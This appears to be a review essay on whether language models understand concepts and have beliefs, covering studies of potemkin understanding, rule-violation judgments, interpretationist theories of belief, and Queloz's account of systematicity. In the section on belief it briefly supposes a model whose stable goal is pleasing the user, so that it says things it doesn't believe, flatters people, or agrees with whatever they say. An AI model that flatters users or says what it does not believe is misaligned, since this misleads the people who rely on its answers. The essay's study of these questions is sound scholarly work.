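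The psychological questions have a different weakness. The models had to say whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. An answer counted as correct if at least two of three experts had given it, but experts can disagree about a stranger's motives. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong 41 per cent of the time on these questions but only 9 per cent on game theory.

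A definition is probably not a good keystone, even for people. Nearly everyone who picked the wrong cards in Wason's experiment could presumably have explained the rule about vowels and even numbers. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate this objection and simulate a stricter keystone, which adds several correct classifications to the definition, but this helped only modestly. However, their standard for understanding was then to answer ten further questions correctly. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would meet that standard in only about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

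None of this explains away GPT-4o's failure to rhyme. A person who could explain ABAB and recognise a bad rhyme could almost always write four rhyming lines. So the study supports its main point, that a good definition from one of these models was weaker evidence of other abilities than the same definition from a person. The rates are less informative, and they come from models of 2024 and early 2025, which were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

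Cappelen and Dever would warn against concluding that the models have no minds, an inference they call the performance–existence fallacy. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody infers that they don't think. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans are mindless because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

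They are right about this, and Mancoridis and colleagues don't say otherwise, since a system that misapplies ABAB can still have a mind. But the inference that Cappelen and Dever recommend to Adam is still open to challenge. If correct answers are evidence that Claude knows about a topic, wrong answers must be evidence that it doesn't, or that its knowledge is patchy. Cappelen and Dever accept that their links can fail. They would also have to accept that a chatbot's definition of a haiku is poor evidence that it can recognise one, if chatbots turn out to define concepts correctly but often misapply them.

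### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about one concept, that of a rule. People judge whether someone has broken a rule partly by its wording and partly by its purpose. In one of the paper's stories, a restaurant forbids dogs to stop pets disturbing the customers.

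| Who comes in | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled customer with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A customer with a friend | No | No |

Nunes and colleagues asked 115 people to rate such cases on a seven-point scale, and asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the same questions. Some of the stories were already online, but the researchers wrote others after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers to those. Wording and purpose both affected the models' ratings, as well as people's.

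The new stories were meant to match the old ones exactly, but people unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to wording in the new ones. Breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new. All four models shifted in the same direction. Nobody had identified the difference between the stories, so it is hard to see how the models could have picked up this pattern without responding to the cases much as people do.

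Newer but smaller models gave similar results when Nunes and colleagues changed the instructions and reversed the scale. Across all these conditions, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

The results of the time-pressure tests were less clear. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more to its wording when they have to wait fifteen. The models answered with a single number, so telling them that they had four seconds didn't change how much computing they did. A competent model should therefore ignore the time limit. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it, but the other two models in the original group didn't. All four of the newer, smaller models also changed their answers, two of them in the way people do. Nunes and colleagues admit that this raises the suspicion that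 those two relied on memorisation, although the effect depended a lot on how the instructions were worded.

They also tested five models that were current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All five responded to both wording and purpose, and for most of them, the length of reasoning made no detectable difference. This test used stories that were already online, so it is weaker evidence about new cases than the test of the older models.

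These findings are compatible with those of Mancoridis and colleagues, because a model, like a person, could understand rules but not haikus. The two studies also measure different things. The rule study compares the models' average ratings with people's, which can hide individual mistakes, and its stories state the rule's purpose, so a model doesn't have to infer it. It also didn't test whether the models could define a rule, though a small sample of their written reasoning gives a hint. The reasoning tended to rely on a rule's wording even when someone had violated only its purpose, and it seldom mentioned the purpose. If that holds up in a larger sample, a model can apply a concept better than it explains it, which is the reverse of potemkin understanding.

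### Whose beliefs they would be

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about attitudes than Cappelen and Dever. They also use a different method, checking whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of the mind. They find strong evidence that models have internal states that can be true or false, and Othello-GPT is one of their main examples. They consider it an open question whether models have beliefs and desires.

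These are separate questions because a belief must also combine with desires to guide action. Philosophers such as Dennett and Davidson, whom Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires together, since a belief is partly a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Fodor also requires the system to have an internal state in its belief box.

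Programs that write software provide some of the best evidence. A coding agent can break a large task into parts, write the code, test it and change its plan when something fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it wants to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications:

- The agent's goals come from the user.
- It typically starts each session with no memory of the last.
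- Its training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order of priority.

The point about goals seems the weakest, because employees get many of their goals from other people and still want to achieve them.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that you can believe something only if you are able to change your mind about it. A chatbot's weights stay fixed after training, which suggests that it can't change its mind, but it can respond to evidence within a conversation. They therefore think that even if Helton is right, a model could have beliefs that last as long as a conversation, though perhaps not the standing beliefs that a person has while asleep.

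They think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves, which makes it hard to see its outputs as serving one set of goals. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

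If each conversation involves a new agent, some of the evidence of incoherence may not show that any one agent is inconsistent. GPT-4o wrote its examples in one query and judged them in another, so the contradiction might be between two agents. But this reply would also weaken Cappelen and Dever's case against Adam. They say that Claude's correct answer about Spain gives us reason to consult it again, but next time we might be consulting a different agent. A defender could plausibly say that the agents resemble one another because they run on the same weights, but then a contradiction between them is again evidence about what those weights contain.

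Lying to please the user doesn't explain the failed rhymes, because a user who asks for an ABAB poem wants one that rhymes. It may explain why a model flatters people or agrees with whatever they say.

### Thoughts that fit together

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, thinks that the debate about John and Mary has distracted people from a more demanding standard. He distinguishes four things that "the systematicity of thought" can mean:

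1. A symmetry in what thinkers can do, as with John and Mary.
2. A structure within each thought, which has parts that can recur in other thoughts.
3. An order among many thoughts, which can fit together more or less well.
4. An ideal for thinkers, who ought to try to make their thoughts fit together.

Fodor used the structure to explain the symmetry, but Queloz points out that the explanation could be reversed. Thoughts may have recurring parts only because people acquire conceptual abilities, such as being able to recognise happiness, and reuse them. He also thinks that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks has lost much of its force, partly because of Lake and Baroni's results. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree, and the uneven performance they found in Lake and Baroni's network supports their view.

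Queloz's "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that strive for order among their thoughts. He describes five dimensions of this order. A chatbot advising a bank would be *consistent* if it never said both that Lucie's missed payments matter and that they don't, *coherent* if its claims supported one another, and *comprehensive* if it left out nothing important. It would be *principled* if its verdict on Lucie followed from general rules, and *parsimonious* if it used a few such rules for everyone instead of inventing a new one for each customer.

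People often fall short of this, which is why Queloz calls it an ideal. He gives five reasons for pursuing it, each with different requirements.

| Purpose | Why order helps | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the world at all | Contradictory claims can't both describe the same thing | Consistency |
| Understanding | To grasp a claim, we need to see what follows from it and what conflicts with it | Coherence |
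| Deciding what to accept | We check new claims against what we already accept | Consistency and coherence |
| Criticism | General rules expose hidden tensions and unfair treatment | Principles, consistently applied |
| Teaching | Organised material is easier to follow and remember | Coherence and parsimony |

How systematic a system needs to be depends on the system, its purpose, and whom it serves. Lucie would want her bank to show that it had applied the same principles to her as to Tom. Someone who asks a chatbot for entertaining trivia may not care whether the answers fit together. Queloz adds that a chatbot that derived everything from first principles would be useless for most conversation.

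This is sensible advice about what to demand of AI systems, but it seems to conflict with the first purpose in the table. Queloz argues that a system indifferent to contradiction isn't thinking at all. He also says that the need for a model to come across as a thinker is ours, and that a programmer may be happy to treat the same model as a pattern-matcher. Both can be true if our needs determine only whether we want a thinker, not whether we have one. If consistency is part of thinking, a model that ignores its own contradictions isn't a thinker, even if a lonely user would like it to be.

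Queloz requires only that a model tend to avoid contradictions and correct them when they come to light. In 2025 he judged that chatbots were still too insensitive to contradictions with what they had said in earlier conversations. Training somewhat encourages consistency within a single response, because human raters tend to mark down a response that contradicts itself. It does much less to encourage consistency across conversations, since a rater who sees only one of them can't notice the conflict.

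The test in which models judged their own examples measures how often they contradict themselves, but not how they respond to the contradiction. Researchers could show a model both answers and see whether it withdraws one, gives a good reason for its choice, and applies the concept correctly the next time. GPT-4o recognised that its verse didn't rhyme. If it could then have written one that did, the failure would look more like a slip. If it had kept explaining the scheme correctly and breaking it, there would be little reason to say that its definition guided its writing.
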